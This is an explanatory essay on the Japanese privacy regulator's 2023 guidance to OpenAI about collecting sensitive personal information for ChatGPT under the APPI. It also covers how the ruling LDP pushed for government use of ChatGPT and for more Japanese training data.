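# Japan's 2023 privacy warning to OpenAI and the ruling party's promotion of ChatGPT

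## What rules applied to ChatGPT in Japan in early 2023?

In spring 2023, lawmakers from Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) urged government ministries to adopt tools like ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released the previous November. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. On 1 June, the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC, 個人情報保護委員会), warned OpenAI not to obtain sensitive personal information for ChatGPT without people's consent. The PPC published a summary the next day in *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023), a notice on the use of generative AI services.

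Japan had no statute on artificial intelligence at the time, so the PPC relied on the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), a general privacy law that parliament passed in 2003. The article numbers below follow the version in Japanese Law Translation's *個人情報の保護に関する法律* (2003), which applied in June 2023.

### The privacy law and its reach

The APPI covers information about a living person that identifies them, either on its own (a name, a date of birth) or when combined with other information that is easy to get. Its main duties apply to businesses that use searchable collections of such information. A separate chapter sets the rules for government bodies.

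Under Article 171, the Act's duties also apply to a business abroad if it handles personal information about people in Japan in connection with supplying goods or services to people in Japan. OpenAI easily met the condition about supplying services, because ChatGPT was open to users in Japan. But the information must also be about people in Japan, so the Act does not let the PPC regulate how OpenAI handles data about people in France, for example. The PPC evidently thought the Act could cover training data, since it addressed its warning to two American companies, OpenAI, L.L.C. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and included people who had never used ChatGPT.

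### Consent for sensitive information

A business may collect ordinary personal information, such as names and job titles on company websites, without consent, as long as it avoids deceit and other improper means (Article 20(1)) and makes its purpose known.

The Act has a stricter rule for "special care-required" personal information, or sensitive personal information for short. Article 2(3) lists race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime, and the cabinet can add other items by order. Careless handling of any of these could expose the person to unfair discrimination or prejudice. Under Article 20(2), a business must not acquire sensitive personal information without the person's prior consent, unless one of eight exceptions applies.

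Most of the exceptions are of little use to a company building a chatbot. A business may acquire sensitive information without consent where another law allows it, or where life, health or property is at stake and consent is hard to get. Similar exceptions cover public health, the welfare of children and helping public authorities carry out their legal duties. Universities and other academic institutions may acquire sensitive information without consent for research, and a company may obtain it from them for that purpose only if they are doing the research jointly. The eighth exception lets the cabinet add comparable cases.

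The seventh exception matters most for training data. A business needs no consent to collect sensitive information that has already been made public by the person concerned, national or local government, academic institutions, the press, professional writers, religious or political organisations, or others named in the PPC's rules. So a company may collect a cancer diagnosis from the patient's own blog or from a newspaper interview. If a neighbour mentions the same diagnosis on a public forum, this exception does not apply, and the company needs the patient's consent.

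A person reading a web page can often tell who posted it, but a crawler, the software that copies pages in bulk, mostly can't. In *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AIを徹底解説* (2026), a slide deck on privacy law and generative AI, 渡邉 (Watanabe), 越田 (Koshida) and colleagues, lawyers at the Miyake firm, argue that a crawl of billions of pages will inevitably pick up accounts of illness, religious beliefs, criminal records and disabilities, and that asking each person for consent is physically impossible. Lawyers who advise businesses have some reason to stress how hard a rule is to follow, but Katsuya Uga, who mostly wants the Act to be tougher, agrees. Uga, professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo and a leading scholar of administrative law, says in an interview, BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), that individual consent was unrealistic for web crawling and that the rule discouraged the most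 conscientious companies most. The consent rule applied in full in 2023, and Parliament relaxed it for some AI development in July 2026.

A developer could not be sure of complying with this rule. It could reduce the amount of sensitive information in its data by skipping websites likely to contain medical or criminal records and filtering what it had collected, but it could not honestly promise that none was left.

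### Stating the purpose

For all personal information, sensitive or not, the Act also requires a business to specify as precisely as it can what it will use the information for (Article 17). When it acquires the information, it must promptly tell the person that purpose or publish it, unless it has already done so (Article 21). If it collects the information directly from the person in writing, including through an online form, it must state the purpose beforehand. It generally needs consent to use the information for anything beyond the stated purpose (Article 18).

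A chatbot developer can meet this duty much more easily, because it can satisfy Article 21 by publishing a notice, without contacting the millions of people whose names appear in its training data. The weakness is that people who have never opened an account have no particular reason to read OpenAI's privacy policy.

According to Watanabe and colleagues, it was unclear whether the rules on the purpose of data use covered pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns general patterns from a very large body of text. It was also unclear whether a company that keeps a trained model is thereby keeping personal data. This second question affects people's rights under Article 35, which lets a person demand that a business erase or stop using data it acquired in breach of Article 20, and go to court if the business refuses. The right covers only personal data that the business holds and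 has the power to correct or delete. Someone whose medical history had gone into a training set might therefore have been able to make this demand about the stored text but not about the model.

### From guidance to orders

The PPC could demand reports and documents from a business and inspect its premises (Article 146). In 2023, it also had four tools for seeking changes in a business's conduct, of which guidance had the lowest threshold for use.

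| Instrument | What the PPC needed | If the business ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance or advice (Article 147) | A need connected with enforcing the duties on business; no finding of a breach | No penalty |
| Recommendation (Article 148(1)) | A breach of a listed duty, Articles 20 and 21 among them, and a need to protect people's rights | No penalty, but the PPC could move towards an order |
| Order (Article 148(2)) | A recommendation that the business had failed to follow without good reason, and an imminent violation of important rights | Criminal penalties; the PPC could also publicise the defiance |
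| Emergency order (Article 148(3)) | A breach from a shorter list, which includes Article 20 but not Article 21, actual harm to important rights, and urgency | The same as for an order |

Acquiring sensitive information without consent was therefore unlawful but carried no punishment in itself. A business could be punished only if it went on to defy an order. The individual responsible then faced up to a year in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million, and the company faced a fine of up to ¥100 million (about $700,000 at the time). The Act contained other offences, such as selling a customer database for illicit gain or lying to the PPC's inspectors, but none that applied to an ordinary web crawl. The PPC also had no power to impose administrative fines, which regulators levy without a criminal trial. Watanabe and colleagues note that a business that profited from a breach could keep the money.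 Uga compares this with the European Union and China, where the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of the previous year's turnover, whichever is higher. Japan's parliament added a limited form of financial penalty in 2026.

Uga says that the PPC had hardly ever issued an order, and counts only one emergency order in the roughly twenty years since the system began. Uga attributes this to the high threshold. The PPC could issue an ordinary order only if a business had ignored a recommendation and a violation of important rights was then imminent, and information leaked onto the internet usually can't be recalled well before that point. The criminal penalties did little to compensate, because a business could avoid them by stopping once it received the order, and police and prosecutors, busy with ordinary crime, seldom pursue breaches of regulatory law. Uga also says that the PPC, with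 about 240 people in 2026, has too few staff to catch every violation.

These facts show that the regulator's formal powers were weak, but businesses may still have complied with it, since orders would also be rare if most firms complied at the first request. Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation* that some organisations in Japan had dropped AI projects after public criticism over privacy, even where they had not necessarily broken any rule. He wrote the paper shortly before the G7 summit of May 2023. A Japanese company with a reputation to protect at home has good reason to heed a published rebuke, but it is much less clear that the same pressure works on a company in California.

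Guidance is easier to issue to a recipient abroad because it is not on the list of measures that need formal service, so the PPC can simply send it. For a recommendation or an order, the PPC must formally serve documents (Article 161), which in another country can mean going through that country's authorities. If six months pass without proof of delivery, the PPC may instead post a notice on its own board, which takes effect after another six weeks (Article 163).

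### Why Japan had no AI statute

The lack of an AI law was deliberate. In 2019 the government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which start from human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The seven more specific principles include privacy protection and innovation. Habuka stresses that the government meant to use AI to achieve these values rather than restrict AI to protect them.

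The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) concluded in a July 2021 report, quoted by Habuka, that "legally-binding horizontal requirements for AI systems are deemed unnecessary at the moment." "Horizontal" requirements apply to AI in every industry. The ministry argued that detailed rules could not keep up with such a fast-moving and complex technology and might stifle it. The government would let companies govern their own use of AI and support them with non-binding guidance, which it would keep revising in consultation with business, experts and the public. METI called this "agile governance". The more general term for relying on guidelines and voluntary standards is soft law.

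Unlike Japan, the European Union and Canada were moving toward general AI laws. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, with obligations that increased with risk, and Canada's government had put forward a bill in 2022. Habuka placed Japan among the countries that preferred guidance plus binding rules for particular sectors, along with the United Kingdom and, for the moment, the United States.

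The arrival of ChatGPT did not change this at first. In May 2023 the government set up an AI Strategy Council, which soon produced a provisional list of issues focused mainly on the risks of generative AI. But the council's immediate aim, Ichikawa writes in CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), was still to encourage voluntary efforts by business.

Japan's soft-law approach to AI did not exempt AI developers from other laws. Japan tended to amend existing laws that hindered AI, with uneven results. Parliament had already changed the Copyright Act so that downloading material to develop an AI model was not an infringement. An APPI amendment that took effect in 2022 created a category of pseudonymised data, which is altered so that it identifies no one unless combined with other information, and lightened the duties attached to it. Habuka expected this to encourage the use of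 data for AI. But Article 41 of the Act does not lift the consent rule for such data, and a business has to acquire information before it can pseudonymise it. In early 2023, a company crawling the Japanese web therefore had an explicit exemption from copyright law but no comparable exemption for the medical histories it collected with the text.

### Party, cabinet and commission

The LDP has been the largest party in most Japanese governments since 1955. In 2023 it governed in coalition with a smaller party, Komeito, and Kishida was both prime minister and LDP president. The lawmakers who promoted ChatGPT worked through a party project team on AI led by Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives. The team belonged to the party and could not instruct ministries.

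Taira's team exerted its influence through the party leadership. *AI web3 White Paper*, a page of nishio's personal notes, reproduces a post in which Taira announced that the LDP's Political Research Council had approved the team's white paper on AI, which made it party policy. On 9 May the team delivered it to Kishida as a proposal. The cabinet would decide what to do with it, though Kishida had an obvious reason to listen because he also led the party.

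The PPC comes under the prime minister's jurisdiction, but its chair and eight members exercise their powers independently (Article 133). The prime minister appoints them for five-year terms with the consent of both Houses of parliament and can dismiss them only on narrow grounds such as bankruptcy, a criminal conviction or misconduct. While in office, they must not hold a post in a political party or actively campaign for one. A minister may ask the PPC to take action against a business in an industry the minister oversees (Article 151), but the Act has no equivalent procedure for asking it not to act.

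This independence has limits. The governing coalition had majorities in both Houses in 2023, so it controlled appointments. Parliament also gave the PPC a mandate, in Article 131, to protect individuals while taking account of what personal information can contribute to new industries and a vigorous economy. And the PPC has less power over the government than over companies. If a ministry mishandles personal information, the PPC can ask for documents, give guidance and make a recommendation, but it cannot issue an order.

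## What did the regulator tell OpenAI, and how binding was it?

The PPC has published only a summary of its warning, a little over a page long. The two main requests in it were that OpenAI not acquire sensitive personal information without consent, and that it explain in Japanese what it uses personal information for. Both requests covered ChatGPT users and people who had never used it.

### What the PPC asked for

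The consent request opens by restating Article 20(2) of the APPI, exceptions included, so up to that point the PPC was only reminding OpenAI of the law. It then listed four things OpenAI should do when collecting information for machine learning:

1. Take the necessary steps to keep sensitive information out of what it collects.
2. As soon as possible after collection, reduce any sensitive information that may have got in, as far as it can.
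3. If sensitive information still comes to light, delete it or make the person unidentifiable, as soon as possible and before turning the material into a training dataset.
4. If the person concerned, the PPC or a similar body asks or instructs OpenAI not to collect sensitive information from a particular site or third party, comply unless there is a legitimate reason to refuse.

None of these steps appears in the Act. The PPC assumed that OpenAI would collect some sensitive information without consent, and listed steps for removing it. It did not say how much OpenAI had to remove or how thoroughly it had to search.

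The PPC also made a request about users who opt out of letting OpenAI train on their prompts, the text they type into ChatGPT. If one of these users enters sensitive information, OpenAI should not handle it without a legitimate reason. "Handle" covers more than training, but answering the user's question presumably counts as a legitimate reason. Otherwise, ChatGPT could not reply to an opted-out user who asks about their own diabetes.

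The request about purposes applied to all personal information, sensitive or not. Article 21 already required OpenAI to make its purposes known, but it doesn't specify a language. OpenAI had disclosed them only in English when the PPC wrote to it, according to the *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* (2024). The Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of privacy regulators, surveyed some of its members for the report, including the PPC. The request about purposes was probably the easiest to satisfy and certainly the easiest for an outsider to check.

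### An illness on a web page

Suppose OpenAI's crawler copies a page which says that a named woman in Osaka has multiple sclerosis.

If the woman wrote the page herself, on her own blog, the exception for self-published information applies and OpenAI needs no consent. It is less clear whether the four steps apply. The PPC introduced them as particular applications of the consent rule, which suggests that they concern only information that needs consent, but it worded them to cover sensitive information in general. A filter for names next to diagnoses would probably remove her post either way. The wording would matter if she later asked OpenAI to stop collecting from her blog. Under the consent rule, OpenAI could continue, but on the broader reading of the four steps, the PPC has asked it to stop unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

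Suppose instead that she told only her friends, and an acquaintance posted the diagnosis on a public forum. No exception applies, and on an ordinary reading of Article 20(2) OpenAI breaks the rule as soon as it stores the page. To follow the four steps, OpenAI should have skipped the forum if posts like this were common there. If it did collect the page, it should have filtered the copy soon afterward and, if it found the diagnosis, deleted it or made the woman unidentifiable before building a training dataset. Removing her name might not be enough if the post also gives her age and employer. She could also ask OpenAI not to collect data from the forum, though she would first have to know that the post existed.

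If the filter misses the post and nobody notices, OpenAI may have followed every step on the PPC's list and still have acquired her medical history without consent. The PPC did not promise that following the steps would count as complying with the Act.

In a mixed case, the acquaintance repeats a diagnosis that the woman has already published. OpenAI could argue that the exception still applies because she made the information public herself, but a crawler that collects only the forum page cannot detect this.

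### Guidance, with OpenAI's name attached

Some English-language accounts overstated the warning's force. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PPC order in the investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT compliance*, an entry in a database of regulation, calls it an order that followed an investigation. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, wrote that the commission "ordered" OpenAI to obtain consent and would act again if the company "continues violating privacy rules".

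The PPC only gave OpenAI guidance, under Article 147. It had not confirmed any specific violation, as The Japan Times (2023) reported the next day, but this did not clear OpenAI. The PPC called its message a 注意喚起 (*chūi kanki*), roughly "calling attention", the same term it used for its notice to the general public.

Like any guidance, the warning carried no penalty of its own. The published summary contains no deadline or request to report back. The PPC said it might take further action if it learned of new concerns, but did not say what it would do if OpenAI failed to address the existing ones. The duties in Articles 20 and 21 were binding with or without the warning, so the PPC could still have issued a recommendation if it had found a breach.

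Publicity gave the warning some extra weight, because the PPC usually keeps the recipients of guidance anonymous. Its *Summary of the FY2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 333 instances of guidance or advice to businesses in the fiscal year that began in April 2023, and only three recommendations. Watanabe and Koshida, two of the Miyake lawyers, note in their client newsletter *個人情報保護法ニュース No.20* (2026) that the Act expressly provides for naming a business only when it has disobeyed an order. They also quote the PPC's fiscal 2025 report, which explains when it names firms that received only guidance. One ground is that the public widely uses the service and harm to people's rights is likely, so that publication can ease public anxiety or prevent further damage. Another is serious lawbreaking, such as deliberate repeat violations. The PPC may not have applied the same test in 2023, but the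 first ground fits ChatGPT well.

Publishing the warning also let the PPC reach other companies. The Global Privacy Assembly describes the warning as a reference for other developers and providers of generative AI, who could expect similar requests if they crawled the Japanese web.

### What the critics objected to

A week after the warning, Sakamaki (2023) collected reactions from Japanese privacy specialists for the regulatory news service MLex in *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny*. Sakamaki notes that the PPC was the second regulator in the world to act against OpenAI, but calls the guidance "only a slap on the hand".

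The PPC did not ask OpenAI to delete sensitive information from models it had already trained. Its cleaning steps apply only until collected material becomes a training dataset, and it said nothing about existing models, including those behind ChatGPT at the time. Several specialists doubted that OpenAI could find and delete a person's sensitive information once it had trained ChatGPT on it. That doubt is fair, since Watanabe and colleagues still described removing particular data from a trained model as technically difficult in 2026. But I think the more serious criticism is that the warning offered nothing to someone whose medical history was already in the training data.

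Ryoji Mori, a privacy lawyer at Eichi Law Offices, asked why the PPC had limited itself to machine learning and left out the data in ChatGPT's prompts and answers. His criticism is only partly right, because the opening request not to acquire sensitive information isn't limited to machine learning, and the PPC also addressed prompts from users who had opted out of training. But it made no request about answers, so the warning didn't directly cover ChatGPT telling a stranger that the woman in Osaka had multiple sclerosis, or inventing an illness for her. The PPC raised the problem only in its alert to the public, where it told users that answers may contain false personal information because the software generates text from probabilities, and left them to judge the risk.

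Hiroshi Miyashita, a law professor at Chuo University, questioned the focus on sensitive information. Miyashita suspected that the PPC had picked an easy target. Stronger enforcement on this point, Miyashita feared, could restrict search engines and sites that aggregate social media posts, while obscuring the problems specific to AI. The Italian regulator had objected to the use of any personal data to improve algorithms. Much of the difference comes from the two laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, whereas the APPI requires consent for collection only when the information is sensitive.

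Yoichiro Itakura, a partner at Hikari Sogo Law Offices, noticed that the PPC seemed to distinguish between "collecting" data and "acquiring" it. On this reading, OpenAI could collect pages that contained sensitive information as long as it cleaned them before it "acquired" anything, which Itakura thought lenient by the PPC's existing standards. The wording gives this reading some support, because the PPC used 取得 (acquire) for what OpenAI must not do without consent and 収集 (collect) for gathering training data, and it allowed for cleaning after collection. But it defined neither word and never said that collection falls short of acquisition. It may instead have accepted that some breaches were unavoidable and asked OpenAI to limit them. Watanabe and colleagues lean towards that view. They say the PPC presented the warning as an application of existing law, but that the warning also seemed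 to go slightly outside it and left unclear whether the acquisition itself was legal.

Itakura's other complaint was that the PPC had never settled the same question for search engines. For example, it had avoided explaining when someone may search Google for a politician's illness without the politician's consent. The warning didn't answer this, since its four steps apply only to machine learning. The PPC later acted against a website that gathered press reports about sex offenders and published their details. According to Watanabe and Koshida, it objected to the site's improper use and disclosure of the information, which still leaves open what a search engine may acquire.

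Itakura said that for companies that only used ChatGPT, the main legal issue was the transfer of personal data to OpenAI overseas. The usual advice was to get consent and keep personal data out of prompts.

The specialists broadly agreed that the PPC probably timed the warning to show that Japan was paying attention, because its chair was about to host a meeting of privacy regulators from the G7 countries. At that meeting, later in June, the regulators issued a joint statement saying that existing laws applied to generative AI. It listed concerns that went well beyond the PPC's warning: children's data, the accuracy of what models generate, attacks that extract personal information from a model, and people's rights to see, correct and delete information about themselves. The regulators also called on developers to build in privacy from the design stage and document their choices in a privacy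 impact assessment. The statement created no new legal duties, but it shows that the PPC knew of the issues its critics had accused it of leaving out.

### Italy and South Korea

Italy's regulator, the Garante, had started with a binding order on 30 March 2023 that temporarily halted ChatGPT in Italy, and it opened an investigation. According to a briefing by Japan's Cabinet Office, *ChatGPT等に対する各国の個人情報保護当局の対応*, the Garante met OpenAI twice, published a list of demands on 12 April and lifted the suspension on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a notice about its training data and opened a form for Europeans, including non-users, to object to training on their data. It also let people request the deletion of false information, though it said it could not yet correct such information. The Garante continued to press for an age-verification system and a public information campaign.

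Within a month the Garante had obtained visible changes, but its later attempt to punish OpenAI failed. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine for training ChatGPT on users' data without an adequate legal basis and not being transparent about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. PPC Land, a marketing news site unconnected with Japan's PPC, reports that the court published its reasoning in May 2026. The court ruled that Italy had lacked jurisdiction and did not find OpenAI innocent, so the annulment is little evidence either way on whether the training was lawful.

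South Korea's regulator was already questioning OpenAI in April 2023. That July it fined the company 3.6 million won ($2,829) for failing to properly report a leak. A software bug had exposed the payment details of some subscribers, including 687 Koreans, according to The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users*. The regulator did not consider OpenAI's protective measures negligent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. The Global Privacy Assembly reports that the regulator also identified other failings, including a lack of consent for processing data and of parental consent for children under 14.

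In March 2024, the Korean regulator followed up with recommendations to six AI companies, including OpenAI. It asked them to better protect identification and credit card numbers in training data, tell users when staff review what they type, and set up a system to fix security flaws quickly. South Korea also ended up relying on recommendations for training data, but it inspected the companies first and included OpenAI's competitors.

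### OpenAI's response and the PPC's follow-up

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the PPC. It issued a new version of its *Privacy policy* (2023) on 23 June, three weeks after the warning, but no public evidence connects the two. The Global Privacy Assembly remarked that OpenAI had stated its purposes only in English "at that time", so OpenAI may have later stated them in Japanese. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI carried out the four steps, because outsiders can't inspect its training data.

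There is no public sign that the PPC took the matter further. The Global Privacy Assembly's 2024 survey of enforcement against generative AI lists no further action from Japan. The published cases in the PPC's summary for fiscal 2024 include an electricity group, a printing contractor and a recruitment firm, but not OpenAI. The PPC does not publish most of its guidance, so it may have followed up privately.

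## What did LDP politicians want from ChatGPT, and did the warning stand in their way?

LDP lawmakers wanted civil servants to use ChatGPT in their daily work, and they wanted models like it to learn from more Japanese text. The warning did little to hinder office use, which the PPC accepted with conditions in a public alert the next day. The warning could conflict with the training goal, because a company that collects more Japanese text from the web will also collect more sensitive information about people in Japan.

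### The white paper of April 2023

The LDP set up Taira's AI project team on 3 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. By 30 March the team had a draft of its white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー* (2023). A summary of the final version, with 13 April in its file name, has the same five chapters as the draft.

The team credited an outside working group with a great deal of help in organising and writing up the arguments. The draft names four lawyers, one of whom served as the group's secretariat, and a McKinsey consultant, who does not appear in the English version.

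In seven hearings, the team heard from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency, from academics including Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, and from companies such as Sony's computer science laboratory, Stability AI and the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks. On 17 March, Microsoft Japan gave a session on ChatGPT and the companies behind it. Microsoft was one of OpenAI's main investors, so it had a financial interest in OpenAI's success. The list of speakers includes no one from the PPC and no consumer or privacy group.

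Much of the draft is about Japan falling behind. Japan placed 29th of 63 countries in a Swiss business school's 2022 ranking of digital competitiveness, and last on some measures, such as the use of data. About 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, compared with 44% in the United States.

The team thought the government should lead by example, partly because Japan has a shrinking workforce and tight public finances. It asked ministries to start several pilot projects immediately, choosing ones that would show results quickly. Its examples included drafting answers for parliament, helping to prepare legislation, analysing statistics, writing minutes, checking application forms for mistakes and answering the public's questions about rules. The team argued that local governments and companies would be more willing to take risks if the state became an early customer.

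The team worried that foreign models had been trained on too little data about Japan. Image generators, for instance, did poorly at producing the Japanese scenes users had in mind. The team proposed supplying suitable Japanese data to domestic and foreign models, building a government-led collection of Japanese text for translation, and archiving public data held by central and local government so that developers could use it. It did not expect Japan to build a competitive model soon with domestic resources alone. It wanted companies to learn by building on foreign models first, while the state kept investing in domestic research and computing power.

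The white paper also discussed regulation, though this got less attention. The team warned that Japan's AI market would probably become isolated if its rules diverged widely from those under discussion abroad. Japan had relied on soft law since 2019, but the team argued that the risks of choosing a completely different framework from Europe and the United States would eventually outweigh the benefits. It proposed studying specific measures, including legislation, in three areas: serious human rights violations, national security and improper interference in democracy.

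The draft lists privacy violations as one example of the first kind of risk, but neither it nor the English version names the APPI or the PPC. The team asked for guidelines on how intellectual property law applies to generative AI, and for quicker ways to relax rules that hold back new businesses. It made no comparable request about privacy law. In spring 2023, then, the party was asking for much more data, some of it governed by privacy law, but was not openly campaigning against the consent rule.

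### Altman's visit

Altman came to Tokyo on 10 April, on his first trip abroad since ChatGPT's launch. He met Kishida and then went to LDP headquarters. Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno, the government's top spokesman, said Kishida and Altman had discussed the technology's merits and its risks, including to privacy and copyright, according to Komiya and Sugiyama's Reuters report *Japan govt eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida* (2023).

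Altman told reporters that he was considering opening an office in Japan and hoped to improve OpenAI's models for the Japanese language and culture. The trade newsletter ETCentric's *OpenAI’s Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023) adds that he promised to cooperate on privacy and data protection. According to the Spanish-language outlet Portal Político, he emphasised to the LDP lawmakers ChatGPT's popularity in Japan, where it already had more than a million daily users. He also told them that Japan could help set the global agenda for regulating AI.

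The lawmakers probably needed little persuading, since their draft calling for government pilots and more Japanese data was already eleven days old when Altman arrived. The industry may still have influenced them, because Microsoft Japan had addressed the team in March. As Sakamaki notes, Altman himself also used his world tour to call for regulation, including an international body that would inspect AI systems.

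OpenAI followed through on Altman's stated intentions to open an office in Japan and improve its models' Japanese. In April 2024 it announced a Japanese branch, with Tadao Nagasaki as president, and gave local businesses early access to a version of its GPT-4 model optimised for Japanese.

### What ministers said and what officials tried

Shortly before Altman met Kishida, Matsuno said the government would consider adopting tools like ChatGPT if concerns about privacy and cybersecurity were resolved. The aim was to reduce civil servants' workload. When asked about Italy's temporary ban, he said only that Japan was aware of what other countries were doing, according to Inquirer's *Japan eyes government AI adoption as OpenAI CEO mulls opening office* (2023).

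Matsuno's condition didn't specify who would decide that the concerns were resolved, or by what test. He said the government would keep evaluating possible uses while it assessed how to respond to problems such as data leaks. Officials started with tasks that raised few privacy concerns.

Taro Kono, the minister for digital transformation, was the cabinet's best-known advocate of AI. He hoped it would "greatly contribute" to changing how the government worked, and he argued that automation did not threaten jobs in a country with a shrinking population. Yet he said in early April that ministries would find it difficult to introduce ChatGPT soon, because it made things up. In May he said he had asked ChatGPT who Kono Taro was, and it had answered that he was the prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *He’s the guy pushing Japan to embrace AI*. Kono had in fact lost the party leadership race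 to Kishida in 2021.

Kono's main objection was therefore accuracy, which the PPC's requests to OpenAI didn't address. He also shared the LDP team's interest in training data. He told the same interviewer that the government was talking with Microsoft and other companies about creating data sets, because there was much less material in Japanese than in English, which could skew the results.

The first reported test in a central ministry came within days of Altman's visit. The Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries wanted to use ChatGPT to simplify its online manuals for people applying for subsidies and other public support. The rules change every year, so staff had to update the instructions across thousands of sites. The Decoder's *Japanese government tests ChatGPT for website updates* (2023) reports that the ministry gave ChatGPT only information that was already public, for privacy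 and security reasons. This was close to the kind of pilot the LDP team had asked for. It also avoided most of the problems Matsuno had raised, since a leak of published subsidy rules would harm nobody. Mistakes were a more serious risk, because a farmer who followed a wrong instruction could lose money.

Local governments also adopted AI, the best-known case being Yokosuka, a port city south of Tokyo. By March 2025, 80% of city employees were reporting higher productivity, and Yokosuka's experience had led to a network of 21 local governments, including Tokyo and Kobe, that shared good practice. The Diplomat (2025) took these figures from OpenAI, which had an interest in the result. The productivity figure is also based on employees' own assessments, which are weaker evidence than a count of hours saved or errors made.

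The cabinet meanwhile set up two bodies to coordinate these efforts. A working-level AI Strategy Team drawn from several ministries was to hold its first meeting on 24 April and work out how officials could use AI in their jobs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*. Above it was the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts. The Japan Times reported that Kishida opened the council's first meeting in May by saying that AI could improve the economy and society but also carried risks, and that the government had to deal with both. He told ministries to move quickly on both, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's news item *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023).

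The new council gave people close to the LDP team direct access to the government. The council's provisional list of issues, dated 26 May, names eight members. Matsuo, the chair, and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony had both spoken at the LDP team's hearings, and a third member, the lawyer Okada of Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, had belonged to its working group. A year later, in the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), the team declared that its 2023 recommendations had largely been realized or were under way. The team was judging its own work, but its claim was reasonable on government use. The state's ambitions have since grown much larger. A Digital Agency presentation of February 2026 describes a plan for more than 100,000 government staff to use the state's own AI tool from May that year.

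### What the alert allowed in offices

On 2 June, alongside its summary of the warning, the PPC published instructions for businesses and public bodies that used generative AI. The instructions for public bodies covered ministries, local governments and most public agencies, but not local assemblies. They applied to both Yokosuka's city hall and the agriculture ministry.

Officials could enter personal information into a service like ChatGPT if they met two conditions. First, they had to make sure they were using or providing only the minimum needed for the purpose the agency had specified. Second, the PPC told them to check thoroughly that the provider would not, among other things, use the information for machine learning, because the agency might be breaking the law if the provider used it for anything other than answering the prompt.

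The second condition follows from the APPI's rules for public bodies. Under Article 69, an agency generally must not use or share the personal information it holds for a purpose other than the one it specified, though there are exceptions. For example, a city that collects medical details to decide on a benefit generally could not give them to OpenAI to improve ChatGPT.

The PPC gave businesses similar advice but set a slightly looser standard. A company had to limit its use to what was necessary for its purpose, whereas an agency had to keep to the necessary minimum. It also mentioned the possibility of consent in its advice to companies but not to agencies.

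The conditions would add work to one of the LDP team's suggested pilots, checking application forms for mistakes. A form for a disability allowance might contain the applicant's name, address, bank account and diagnosis. ChatGPT doesn't need any of these details to find empty boxes, so an official should remove them before pasting in the form. ChatGPT would need the diagnosis to check that it matches the category of allowance, but still not the name or bank account. The official would also have to check, in the contract or the service's settings, that OpenAI would not train on the form. The pilot would still be possible, but these steps would reduce the time it was supposed to save.

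The conditions mattered less for the team's other ideas. An answer for parliament about rice subsidies might draw entirely on published statistics and earlier answers, and a reply to someone asking when an office opens needs no personal information. Such work could still involve confidential government information, which Matsuno had said the government must keep from leaking, but the PPC's alert covered only personal information.

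One part of the warning made office use safer. The PPC asked OpenAI not to handle sensitive information from users who had opted out of training, unless it had a legitimate reason. Officials who read the terms of service still can't see what happens on OpenAI's servers, so it helps that the regulator also asked the company to respect their opt-out.

The PPC wrote that it had tried to balance people's rights against the public benefits of new technology, and listed innovation, productivity, better education and help with problems such as climate change. A lawmaker promoting ChatGPT could have agreed with that statement. The balance need not have been a concession to the LDP, since parliament had already written a similar one into the Act's statement of purpose.

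### Where the consent rule did bite

The LDP team also hoped OpenAI would raise the share of Japanese text in its training data, which Altman had more or less offered to do. The obvious way was to collect more of the Japanese web, but OpenAI would then run into the consent rule more often.

Some of the team's proposals mostly avoided the problem. Developers could train models on official reports and statistics, because the Act lets a business acquire sensitive information that the government has already published. The team also wanted training data to include more computer code, which seldom contains sensitive information such as medical histories.

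Health data was the hardest case. The draft describes the medical data Japan has collected under universal health insurance as a national strength, and attributes developers' difficulty in using it to obstacles such as incompatible formats. It does not mention consent. But medical history is sensitive personal information, and under Article 27 a business such as a private hospital generally needs a patient's consent before sharing the patient's data with someone else, whatever its format. The team did propose clarifying the rules under which government bodies could pass public data to third parties, so it evidently knew that better archives would not be enough.

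The obstacle was the consent rule, which predated the warning. It already applied to OpenAI in April, when the LDP was asking for more Japanese data, and it would have applied equally to Microsoft or a Japanese start-up. The PPC's warning made the rule harder to ignore, but it asked OpenAI only to filter what it collected, not to stop collecting Japanese text.

The warning therefore conflicted with only part of what the LDP wanted, and only to a limited degree. A ministry could follow the alert and still use ChatGPT without delay, but a company that wanted to train a model on the Japanese web faced a rule it could not fully obey. The white paper did not propose a solution to that problem.

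### Two readings from June 2023

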